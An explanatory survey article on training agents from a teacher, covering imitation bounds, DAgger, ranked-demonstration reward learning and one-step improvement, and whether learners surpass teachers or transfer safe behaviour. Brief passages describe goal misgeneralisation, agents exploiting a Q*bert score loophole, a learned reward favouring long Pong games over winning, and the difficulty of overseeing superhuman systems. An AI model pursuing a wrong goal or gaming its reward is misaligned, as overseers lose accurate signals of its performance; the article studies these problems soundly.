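# Learning from a teacher: whether a trained agent can surpass its teacher, and whether what it learns transfers to new environments

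## Teachers, learners and what counts as surpassing or transferring

Learning from a teacher is a family of machine learning methods in which a person or program that knows something about a task guides the training of another program, the learner. The learner may steer a car or a robot arm, play a game, answer questions or operate software. The teacher may show it what to do, correct it, take over the controls, or grade what it did. Companies that build chat assistants use grading on a large scale. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer.

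Two questions about such training matter to anyone who supervises the trained agent. The first is whether the agent can surpass its teacher, and if so, how and up to what limit. The second is how far safe behaviour learned from the teacher transfers to environments where the agent never trained. The answers depend heavily on what "surpass" and "transfer" mean, since each word can mean several things.

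### Situations, actions and rewards

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) introduce their training method in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* with the example of a student driver whose instructor sits alongside, ready to take over. This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. Researchers call the driver's situation at each moment a state, which includes the car's speed, the cyclist ahead and the colour of the light. The driver picks an action, such as braking or turning the wheel, which changes the state, and then has to choose again.

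A policy is the rule that links situations to actions. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines it as a function that assigns a probability to every possible action in every state. For example, a driver's policy at an amber light might be to brake nine times in ten and otherwise drive on. In current systems, a neural network usually computes these probabilities.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and error, the learner also receives a number, the reward, after each action, and it adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over time. A driving program might earn one point for each stretch of road it covers and lose a hundred for a collision. The total reward over an episode, here one drive, is the return. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.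 With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten points three steps from now count as 7.29.

A reward concerns the present moment, while a value function forecasts. In the standard definition, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, also use, the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the return one can expect from $s$ onwards if $\pi$ chooses every action:

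$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big]$$

A companion function, written $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Overtaking on a blind bend earns points for progress in the next second but has a low value, because a car may be coming the other way. Value depends on the policy $\pi$ as well as the state $s$. The same busy junction can have a high value for the instructor and a low one for the beginner, who may well stall in the middle of it.

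All this assumes that someone can write down the reward, and often nobody can. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. Most people recognise considerate driving when they see it, for example, but few could write rules for scoring it. In such cases, training has to extract the teacher's knowledge of what good behaviour is.

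### Four things a teacher can give

Metz and colleagues classify human feedback along nine dimensions. The two that matter most here are whether the teacher instructs or evaluates, and whether the teacher gives feedback unprompted or in response to a query.

In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task and the learner records each situation and the action the teacher took. Training the learner to reproduce those actions is called imitation, and doing so from a fixed set of recordings is called behaviour cloning. The recordings cover only the situations the teacher gets into, so those of a good driving instructor contain few skids.

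Corrections and takeovers start from the learner's own behaviour. When an instructor intervenes by taking the wheel, the learner can infer that its last action was bad, see what to do instead, and collect an example from a situation that its own driving produced. Peng and colleagues stress that their guardian shows the way out of danger instead of simply ending the drive. Because the teacher chooses when to intervene, the absence of feedback also carries some information, and Metz and colleagues point out that one can read it as silent agreement.

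The learner can also start the exchange by asking the teacher for help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, describes robots that ask when a situation looks unfamiliar or when they estimate a poor chance of finishing the task. The answer resembles a correction, but it can arrive before the mistake, which is especially useful when the mistake is irreversible. The weakness is that the learner has to notice what it doesn't know. If it doesn't ask, the teacher's silence is not evidence of approval or disapproval.

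Grades and labels judge what the learner did. A grade may be absolute (seven out of ten) or relative (this drive was better than that one). *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes corrective feedback, which concerns how to improve, from evaluative feedback, which concerns how well the agent is doing. A learner with only grades therefore has to find good actions by its own exploration, but its teacher need not be able to perform the task. Zhang and colleagues compare such a teacher to a sports coach, who helps professional athletes without being able to match them. A label that marks the correct answer to a question can serve equally well as a judgment of what the learner wrote or as an example to copy.

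*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a way to model what a learner can infer about the goal from each of these kinds of guidance. It treats every piece of guidance as a choice that the teacher made among options, some of them unspoken. The model assumes that the teacher picks an option $c$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r(c)}$, where $r(c)$ is the reward of the behaviour that the option stands for and $\beta$ measures the teacher's reliability. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large the teacher almost always picks the best option.

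Their running example is a robot that crosses a room with a rug. Suppose a person sees two paths to the goal, one across the rug and one around it, and prefers the path around. The robot can discard every reward function that favours treading on the rug, but it learns nothing about the goal, because both paths reach it. If the person instead demonstrates the path around the rug, the robot can infer more, since the options the person passed over include paths that never reach the goal. Pressing an off switch also fits the scheme, because the person has preferred a robot that stands still from now on to whatever the robot was about to do.

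Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use the same idea to compare kinds of feedback by how many candidate reward functions each leaves possible. With five pieces of each kind, demonstrations leave the fewest candidates and emergency stops leave the most. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the fewest, because a teacher can compare any two behaviours, including clumsy ones that no competent person would demonstrate.

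### What counts as surpassing

A precise definition of surpassing needs a measure that is independent of both teacher and learner. The reward function that expresses the teacher's goal can serve as that measure. The learner surpasses the teacher if it has a higher expected return when each acts alone from the same starting situations. Each must act alone because, as Peng and colleagues warn, a learner can collect high reward under an instructor who keeps rescuing it and still be unable to finish the task unaided.

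Copying accuracy cannot measure whether a learner surpasses its teacher, because it counts any departure from the teacher's actions as an error, even an improvement. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) states that imitation learners are generally designed to replicate the expert rather than outperform it. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that many methods assume, without checking, that the expert is optimal, which constrains the resulting policies.

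Under the definition, a learner can surpass its teacher in different ways. The most modest is by being more consistent. An instructor who forgets to check the mirror one time in twenty can train a driver who never forgets, even though that driver has no skill the instructor lacks. Consistency removes random slips but not systematic errors, which the teacher makes every time the situation arises.

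A learner may also achieve the teacher's own goal better than the teacher does by doing things the teacher never did, such as taking a smoother line through a corner or a quicker route across town. A driving instructor could not have demonstrated the new line but can see that the car arrived sooner and safely.

A learner may also do things that its teacher cannot judge. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, discuss scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) distinguishes hard tasks that people can supervise only unreliably from those for which human supervision may be unavailable.

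This last kind of surpassing is the hardest to verify. Anyone can count how often a driver forgets to check the mirrors, and a chess teacher who cannot see the point of a move can still see who won the game. But sometimes the teacher can judge neither the action nor the outcome, as with a long medical opinion whose consequences will take years to appear. The teacher then has trouble telling a better answer than their own from a plausible mistake, and a disagreement with the learner does not show which of them is wrong. Collecting more grades from the same teacher does not help, because those grades are unreliable.

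Researchers get around this by using a better judge only for the final evaluation. Bowman and colleagues describe an experimental design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenters choose a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who then mark the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, which clinicians then check. Experiments that train a strong language model on a weaker model's labels are similar, because the researchers hold back the correct answers for the test.

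The design depends on a distinction between capability and alignment. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a moderate amount of further training on good examples, would make it perform well. They call a capable model misaligned if it still performs badly when simply asked to do the task. They hope for supervision methods that work on the first attempt without experts to check the result, since nobody could do that checking for a system beyond the best experts.

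### What counts as transfer

Transfer concerns how a trained agent performs in new environments. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set the strict condition that the learner gets no further training in the new environment and no data from it. Procgen, a suite of video games that generates its own levels, shows the usual procedure. A policy trains on 200 fixed levels of a game and is then tested on the full range of levels. Levels kept out of training are called held-out environments. The generalisation gap is the drop in performance between training and test. Kirk and colleagues caution against reading it by itself, because a policy that acts at random in both has a gap of zero.

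The smallest change is a new scene for the same task. A learner driver goes to another town, in the rain, but the goal and the controls stay the same. A new task is a larger change because the goal itself differs, as when a driver taught on leisurely tours has to deliver parcels against the clock. Many agents now face this change because users specify the task only after the system is deployed. A new way of acting is a larger change still. A student who has passed the written theory test knows the right answers about stopping distances, and now has to press a brake. A language model makes a similar jump when developers who trained it to converse let it run commands, send email or steer a robot. If it has learnt to decline a request in words, it must now decline by not using a tool.

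These steps only roughly track difficulty, since a drastic change of scene can be harder than a slight change of task. Some experiments use finer steps. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tests agents on new instances of familiar tasks, then on scenarios with different documents and tools but the same underlying rules, then on permissions with new wording and scope, and finally on mechanisms that involve different operations.

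### Ability and safe behaviour

At each of these steps, an agent's ability to do a task and its ability to do it safely may or may not carry over, and the two need separate measurement. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for unseen tasks in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, and they divide safety into risk avoidance and risk handling. Risk avoidance means staying out of states that the agent knows to be off limits, such as a restricted area. Risk handling means coping with trouble that comes anyway, such as a gust of wind or a phishing email, without a large loss of return. Testing safety alone can mislead, because an agent that does nothing enters no forbidden area, so *Shortcuts and Boundaries* measures useful authorised work alongside violations.

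*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar distinction between two failures of transfer. A policy may act incompetently in a new setting, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where a game-playing agent can still get through new levels but does not try to collect the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) narrows the definition to cases where the model is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

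A learner can keep a wrong goal despite good teaching. If every road in a learner driver's town has a speed limit of 30, "keep to 30" and "obey the sign" produce identical driving, so no number of lessons there will show which rule the learner is following. Larian and colleagues show formally that even unlimited feedback in a single environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* explains that an agent that plans towards a mistaken goal does more harm when it gets better at predicting the effects of its actions.

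The worrying case for supervisors is a learner that has surpassed its teacher and is working in an environment where the teacher never trained it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who see a "tautological challenge" in relying on people to monitor systems built to improve on human performance. Methods to help people monitor such systems have been proposed and tested in limited experiments, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such a protocol in production. Where people cannot check the work, safety depends in large part on whether the safe behaviour they taught earlier has transferred along with the ability.

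## What a learner gains from copying alone

Behaviour cloning turns teaching into a prediction problem. The developer records the teacher at work and cuts the recordings into pairs, each holding a situation and the action the teacher took in it. For each situation, a neural network gives a probability to every possible action, and training raises the probability of the one the teacher chose. When the predictions stop improving on recordings kept aside for checking, the network takes over the task. In symbols, training picks the policy $\pi$ that minimises

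$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)$$

where $s_t^i$ and $a_t^i$ are the situation and the teacher's action at step $t$ of recording $i$. This quantity, the log loss, becomes large when the learner gives a tiny probability to something the teacher did. Language models learn to continue text by minimising the same loss.

### Why small errors compound

A low loss shows that the learner predicts the teacher's actions well in the situations the teacher encountered. But once the learner acts, its own actions affect which situations it encounters next. Suppose a cloned driver drifts half a metre towards the kerb. The teacher seldom drove there, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back. The learner's next action is closer to a guess and may take the car further off course.

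Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on this. Let an episode last $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner departs from the teacher's action, measured in the teacher's situations. If $J(\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the teacher's, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

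The learner departs from the teacher somewhere in the episode with probability at most $T\varepsilon$. In the worst case, it then incurs full cost on every remaining step, up to $T$ in total. Multiplying the two gives the bound $T^2\varepsilon$.

With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a learner matches its teacher 99.9% of the time and has up to a one in ten chance of making a mistake during the episode. A mistake can add up to 100 to the total cost, so the bound allows an extra cost of 10. Doubling the episode length quadruples that figure. The bound is tight, since on some problems a copying learner does incur this much extra cost.

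### DAgger: labels for the learner's own mistakes

The remedy is to teach the learner how to recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove that if the learner's error is $\varepsilon$ in the situations its *own* behaviour produces, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher acts from then on. With $u = 1$, the example above gives 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 instead of 10. If the teacher can steer back to the lane within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the drive is, but if one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

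Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the examples this requires:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the developer trains a first learner on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task, and the teacher labels every situation it reached with the action they would have taken there.
3. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new learner on the whole pool.
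4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the developer keeps the learner that does best in validation.

The teacher may also choose some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor first learner doesn't fill the pool with irrelevant situations. After roughly $uT$ rounds, one of the learners meets the bound plus a constant, and that constant shrinks with further rounds. The comparison of 10 with 0.1 favors DAgger a little because it gives both methods the same $\varepsilon$. Recovering from odd positions may be harder to learn than ordinary driving, so the error on situations the learner itself reaches may well be larger.

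In the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, a person steered a kart around a track floating in space, and the learner had to steer from a small image of the screen. When the learner only copied the person, recording more laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In *Super Mario Bros.*, Ross and colleagues found that a learner that only copied its teacher often got Mario stuck against an obstacle. The teacher, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never showed how to get free when right next to one.

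### How newer theory revises the bounds

For over a decade the usual conclusion was that copying from recordings needs data that grows with $T^2$, while an interactive teacher reduces this to $T$. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the estimate for recordings is too pessimistic. The older argument bounds the chance of a departure from the teacher at a typical step, which shrinks like $1/n$ with $n$ recordings, and then multiplies by $T$ to cover the episode. The paper instead bounds the chance of any departure in the whole episode, and proves that training with the log loss makes this chance shrink like $1/n$ too.

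Their proof uses the fact that learner and teacher are in exactly the same situations until the learner first departs from what the teacher would do. The chance of at least one departure is therefore the same whether one follows the teacher's drive or the learner's, and drifting into strange situations cannot increase it. If that chance is 0.001 over 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, which matches DAgger's guarantee. The inequality with $T^2\varepsilon$ still holds, but learners can do much better than that bound with the same number of recordings.

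For a teacher who always acts the same way in the same situation, the full result is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ now counts reward instead of cost, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could end up with, and $\delta$ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. The length of the episode appears only through $R$. If the task pays one point for success at the end, length makes no difference. Foster and colleagues also prove that, in general, no interactive method can improve on this. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *Beam Rider*, the gap between clone and teacher did not grow with the length of the episode.

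The result holds only if the learner uses one network for all steps, as nearly all practical systems do, and that network can represent the teacher's policy. If the teacher's actions vary, the error can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it can take four times as many recordings.

This theory probably doesn't apply to the kart because it assumes that the learner can represent its teacher. A rule that computes the steering angle as a weighted sum of pixels can hardly reproduce a person's driving, however many laps it is trained on. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) support this explanation. When the learner could not fully represent its teacher, the performance lost by cloning grew strongly with episode length, while the loss with DAgger grew less. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) attributes the advantage of interactive methods to the learner encountering,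 during training, the situations its own behaviour produces.

Robots raise a separate problem because motor commands are continuous. A program choosing between chess moves can match its teacher exactly, but a robot will always be slightly off, commanding 3.17 degrees where its teacher commanded 3.18. A bound on the chance of any departure is therefore useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the damage can be far worse than $T^2\varepsilon$. In some tasks, any smooth, deterministic learner's error when it acts exceeds its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even when the teacher is smooth and deterministic and the machine is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves.

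In one proof, a learner must control one of two possible machines, each with its own teacher, and has too little data to tell which machine it has. Each teacher's corrections stabilize that teacher's machine but destabilize the other. Sending no commands would be safe on both machines but would copy the teacher poorly. A learner that copies well therefore destabilizes one of the two machines, and its small errors grow there. In the same study's simulation of such a machine, doing nothing eventually outperformed every cloned policy.

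A learner can get around the theorem with demonstrations that spread widely enough around the usual path, or with a more complicated policy. Examples are a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise, and a policy that commits to several actions at a time (action chunking). In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), the worst-case growth over $H$ steps falls from $2^H$ to about $(k+1)^{H/k}$ for chunks of $k$ actions, provided that the learner fits the teacher well over the entire chunk. Over 24 steps with chunks of 8, that is 729 instead of nearly 17 million. In theory, a policy that acts on an older observation gains just as much, so the benefit comes from predicting the teacher's actions from earlier situations, not from committing to several actions.

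### When a copier beats its teacher

All these bounds limit how much worse a learner can perform than its teacher. Whether the learner can outperform the teacher depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes.

Suppose a task has ten steps, each with one right action, and the teacher has an independent 30% chance of error at each step. The teacher gets all ten right with probability $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%. A learner that matches the teacher's action frequencies also succeeds 2.8% of the time. A learner that takes the teacher's most frequent action at each step succeeds every time, because that action is always the right one.

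*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves in general that a learner that perfectly matches the mixture of its teachers earns the average of their rewards, so it cannot beat the best of them. It also proves that a learner can beat them by taking the most probable action, as happens when a single teacher knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. In language models, the temperature setting controls this choice. At 1 the model draws from the probabilities it learned, and near 0 it nearly always picks the most probable option.

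Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained models to predict the next move in online chess games, using only games between players rated below a ceiling. Models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero, but the model with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass its data. Their explanation is that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who blunders at random, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. Consistent with this, stronger players' moves varied less in common positions. Lowering the temperature improved play mostly in a small number of positions, as one would expect if the model was mainly avoiding blunders. The researchers stress that the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

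A learner that copies many teachers can do much better than any one of them. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated experts who each had only 20% of the facts about a fictional world right. A language model trained on paragraphs from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. The experts' errors were random and spread over many wrong answers, so the true answer still came up most often.

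People tend to share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out, and voting then reproduces the mistake. Copying a single teacher also reproduces its systematic errors. If the teacher in the ten-step task always gets step six wrong, a perfect copy does too and never completes the task. Always choosing the teacher's most frequent action can make matters worse. If the teacher makes the same mistake at step six in six attempts out of ten, the learner will make it in all ten.

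Copying can sometimes get around shared misconceptions, but only if there are several teachers who know different things. A model can do better than each of its sources if people write more about subjects they understand, because the right answer is then the most common one on each subject. It may also combine facts that no single source had together.

The ten-step example also assumes that the learner has seen enough recordings. If a slip at any step takes the task off the right path, only $0.7^9$, or about 4%, of the recordings reach step ten on that path. At 100 steps almost none would. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that if the teacher's actions are corrupted with probability $\eta$ at each step, matching the clean teacher from recordings alone can require data that grows like $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$, where $H$ is the number of steps.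 For $\eta = 0.1$ and 100 steps, that factor is about 46,000.

Asking the noisy teacher for labels in the situations the learner itself reaches removes the exponential factor. The learner acts on its best current guess, so it stays on the right path longer and collects the teacher's advice there, where the random errors cancel out. Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a small language model that had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out each step. The teacher had a 0.2 probability of erring at each word, and after its first error it wrote nonsense. Their method reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and standard interactive training learned nothing even after more than a million queries. The older case for DAgger therefore still holds in a new form, in which an interactive teacher matters most when the teacher is unreliable.

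### Inferring the goal behind ranked demonstrations

A learner that takes the teacher's most frequent action can't do anything the teacher never does. To go further, it needs to work out what the teacher was trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning agent can then pursue that reward by trial and error. The standard version looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal, which keeps the agent near the teacher's level of performance.

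Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use a ranking instead. In their method, T-REX, a neural network $\hat r$ gives each situation a reward, and training adjusts it until better demonstrations have higher totals. The probability that demonstration $j$ beats demonstration $i$ is

$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}$$

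Suppose a robot that walked two metres is ranked above a robot that walked one metre. A reward for moving forward explains this ranking, and that reward is even higher for walking ten metres, which nobody demonstrated.

For each Atari game, the researchers took 12 recordings from partly trained agents and compared thousands of short clips from them. They then trained a new agent for 50 million frames on the reward inferred from these comparisons.

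*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, which doesn't need the demonstrations to be ranked. It clones the teacher and records the clone playing 20 games at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100% random actions. D-REX ranks the 100 recordings, placing those with less noise higher, and then applies T-REX to them. The two methods started from different demonstrations, so the table gives the best demonstration for each.

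| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Best demonstration | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

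T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in eight of nine tasks, two of which involved simulated robots. These results come from the best of three training runs, so they overstate how well both methods typically perform. The very high *Q\*bert* scores also need careful interpretation. T-REX's agent found a repeatable way to score that no demonstration contained, although its inferred reward tracked the true score poorly. D-REX's agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

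Brown, Goo and Niekum also give a condition that guarantees surpassing the teacher. The teacher must fall short of the best possible return by more than

$$\epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error of the inferred reward in any situation, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the best policy's. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward error counts 200 times over. A poor teacher is thus easier to beat than a good one, and a learner that starts from a near-perfect teacher needs a near-perfect reward.

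T-REX depends on the ranking of its demonstrations. It coped with about 15% wrong comparisons on a simulated hopping robot, but the researchers introduced those errors by random swaps. When paid online workers ranked the Atari recordings, their comparisons were right only 63% to 88% of the time, and T-REX still beat the demonstrations in five of the eight games. Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because the network will fit them as if they were the goal. Even with a correct ranking, the network can learn to reward the wrong feature. In *Pong*, T-REX's inferred reward came to favour long games over winning.

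D-REX assumes that more noise always means worse play, an assumption that *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns may not hold in more complex domains. For example, a few random button presses might free the cloned Mario stuck against an obstacle, so the noisier clone would get further. D-REX would still rank the noisier recordings lower, and the inferred reward could then penalize getting past the obstacle.

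## Improving on the teacher with a reward

T-REX and D-REX infer a reward from the teacher's demonstrations, but in many tasks the reward can come from another source. The rules of Go determine who won, a camera can show whether a plug is in its socket, and a short program can check the answer to a sum. A learner trained on such a reward is not limited to its teacher's level.

Imitation counts every departure from the teacher as an error, so, as *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) points out, the teacher is optimal by that measure. If a driving agent is instead rewarded for arriving quickly and safely, the teacher may score 60 and a learner could score 80.

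The rules for updating a neural network show the same difference. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used both kinds of training on a Go program. Imitation lowers the log loss by moving the network's parameters in the direction $\nabla \log \pi(a_{\text{teacher}} \mid s)$. Their reinforcement learning rule, a policy gradient, is

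$$z\,\nabla \log \pi(a_{\text{learner}} \mid s)$$

where $a_{\text{learner}}$ is the move the learner itself chose, and $z$ is +1 if it went on to win the game and −1 if it lost. The teacher no longer appears. If an unusual move tends to precede wins, it becomes more probable, whether or not any person would have played it. The rule is slow, though, because it credits every move of a won game, including the blunders, and only over many games do the good moves stand out.

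Learning from the reward alone is especially slow at first, because an untrained agent almost never succeeds. Many systems therefore start by copying a teacher and rely on the reward later. In *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision*, Zhang, Balkcom and Li (2019) make this shift gradually. Their simulated robots act on a weighted average of the teacher's and the learner's commands, and the teacher's weight shrinks towards zero. The learner is also trained to resemble the teacher, but the weight on this training signal shrinks too, because a constant weight would keep the learner from becoming much better than the teacher. In a simulated moon landing, they cut the teacher's weight in the average by 6% every four episodes, which brought it below 1% after 300 episodes.

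### One-step improvement

A learner can also use a reward while still relying heavily on its teacher. DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad, and Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, show where that can lead. On a road beside a cliff, a learner can make its teacher very easy to imitate by driving straight off the edge, because from then on the teacher would simply go straight. Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), looks at what each action leads to:

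1. The learner drives until a randomly chosen moment. In the first round, the teacher does this part too.
2. The learner tries some action, possibly one the teacher would never take.
3. The teacher takes over and drives to the end, and the developer records the return from the trial action onwards.
4. As in DAgger, the developer pools the data and trains a new learner for the next round, here to choose the actions with the best recorded outcomes.

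The records estimate $Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ if the teacher $\pi^*$ acts from then on. (Some methods use the same values to decide when a teacher should take control.) The new policy picks the best action by this measure:

$$\pi'(s) = \arg\max_a Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$$

With exact values, this policy can't do worse than the teacher. Suppose the learner drives the first $t$ steps and the teacher drives the rest. At $t=0$ the teacher drives all the way, and at $t=T$ the learner does. Each time the handover moves one step later, the expected return changes by the difference between the learner's action and the teacher's action at that step, both valued with the teacher driving afterwards. Adding up these changes gives

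$$J(\pi') - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi'}\Big[Q^{\pi^*}(s_t,\pi'(s_t)) - Q^{\pi^*}(s_t,\pi^*(s_t))\Big]$$

where $J$ is the expected return. No term is negative, because $\pi'$ always takes the action with the highest value. The learner beats the teacher if it ever reaches a situation where some action is better than the teacher's.

Real learners only estimate these values, and they may be unable to represent the best choice everywhere. The guarantee for AggreVaTe therefore includes an error term, but *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* notes that this term can be negative if the learner can represent a policy better than the teacher's. The guarantee can then imply that the learner outperforms its teacher.

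### Why one step is only a local improvement

Suppose a driver at point A can stay on a slow road, which gives a reward of 5, or overtake, which leads to point B. B has several exits, and the best gives a reward of 12. The teacher takes the slow road. Whether the learner overtakes depends on how well the teacher would do at B, where the teacher never goes.

| | Teacher would earn 8 at B | Teacher would earn 3 at B |
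|---|---|---|
| Value of the slow road | 5 | 5 |
| Value of overtaking, if the teacher acts afterwards | 8 | 3 |
| Learner's choice at A | overtake | slow road |
| Learner's return | 12 | 5 |

If the teacher would earn 8 after overtaking, overtaking beats the slow road, so the learner overtakes. At B the learner chooses again and takes the exit worth 12, since the drive ends there and the teacher's skill no longer matters. That is more than the teacher would have earned on either route. If the teacher would choose badly at B and earn only 3, overtaking looks worse, so the learner stays on the slow road and misses the 12.

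In the second case, the teacher's policy has to change in two places at once. Overtaking and then using the teacher's exit lowers the return from 5 to 3. Improving only the exit changes nothing, because the teacher never reaches B. One-step improvement evaluates each change as if the teacher made every later decision, so it does not lead to overtaking.

Full reinforcement learning values an action by the best that the learner itself could do afterwards:

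$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. With $\gamma = 1$, B is worth 12 because its best exit pays 12. Overtaking is then worth 12 as well, however badly the teacher would have done there. The drawback is that the learner has to try the exits at B to discover this. In a long task there are far too many such places to try them all.

A compromise is to repeat the one-step improvement, sometimes using the learner's own policy in place of the teacher's. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) does this with an algorithm called LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search). After each trial action, a coin toss determines whether the teacher or the learner finishes the episode. Suppose the learner already knows the right exit at B and would earn 12 there, while the teacher would earn 3.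 Trials of overtaking then earn 7.5 on average, so the learner now overtakes.

Chang and colleagues tested this on parsing, in which a program works out which words in a sentence depend on which others. One teacher always chose the best available step, one chose well only in obvious cases, and one chose any legal step. The table gives the percentage of words that the trained learner attached correctly.

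| Who finishes the trial episodes | Optimal teacher | Mediocre teacher | Arbitrary teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Teacher or learner, by coin toss | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Learner | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

The coin toss barely hurts the learner when the teacher is optimal, and keeps it from failing when the teacher is useless. Chang and colleagues prove that LOLS either does much better than its teacher or ends up competitive with the teacher and close to a local optimum, a policy that no single changed decision improves. They also prove that on some tasks with $T$ decisions, any method that changes one decision at a time needs a number of updates that grows like $2^T$ to reach a local optimum, which is on the order of a billion for 30 decisions.

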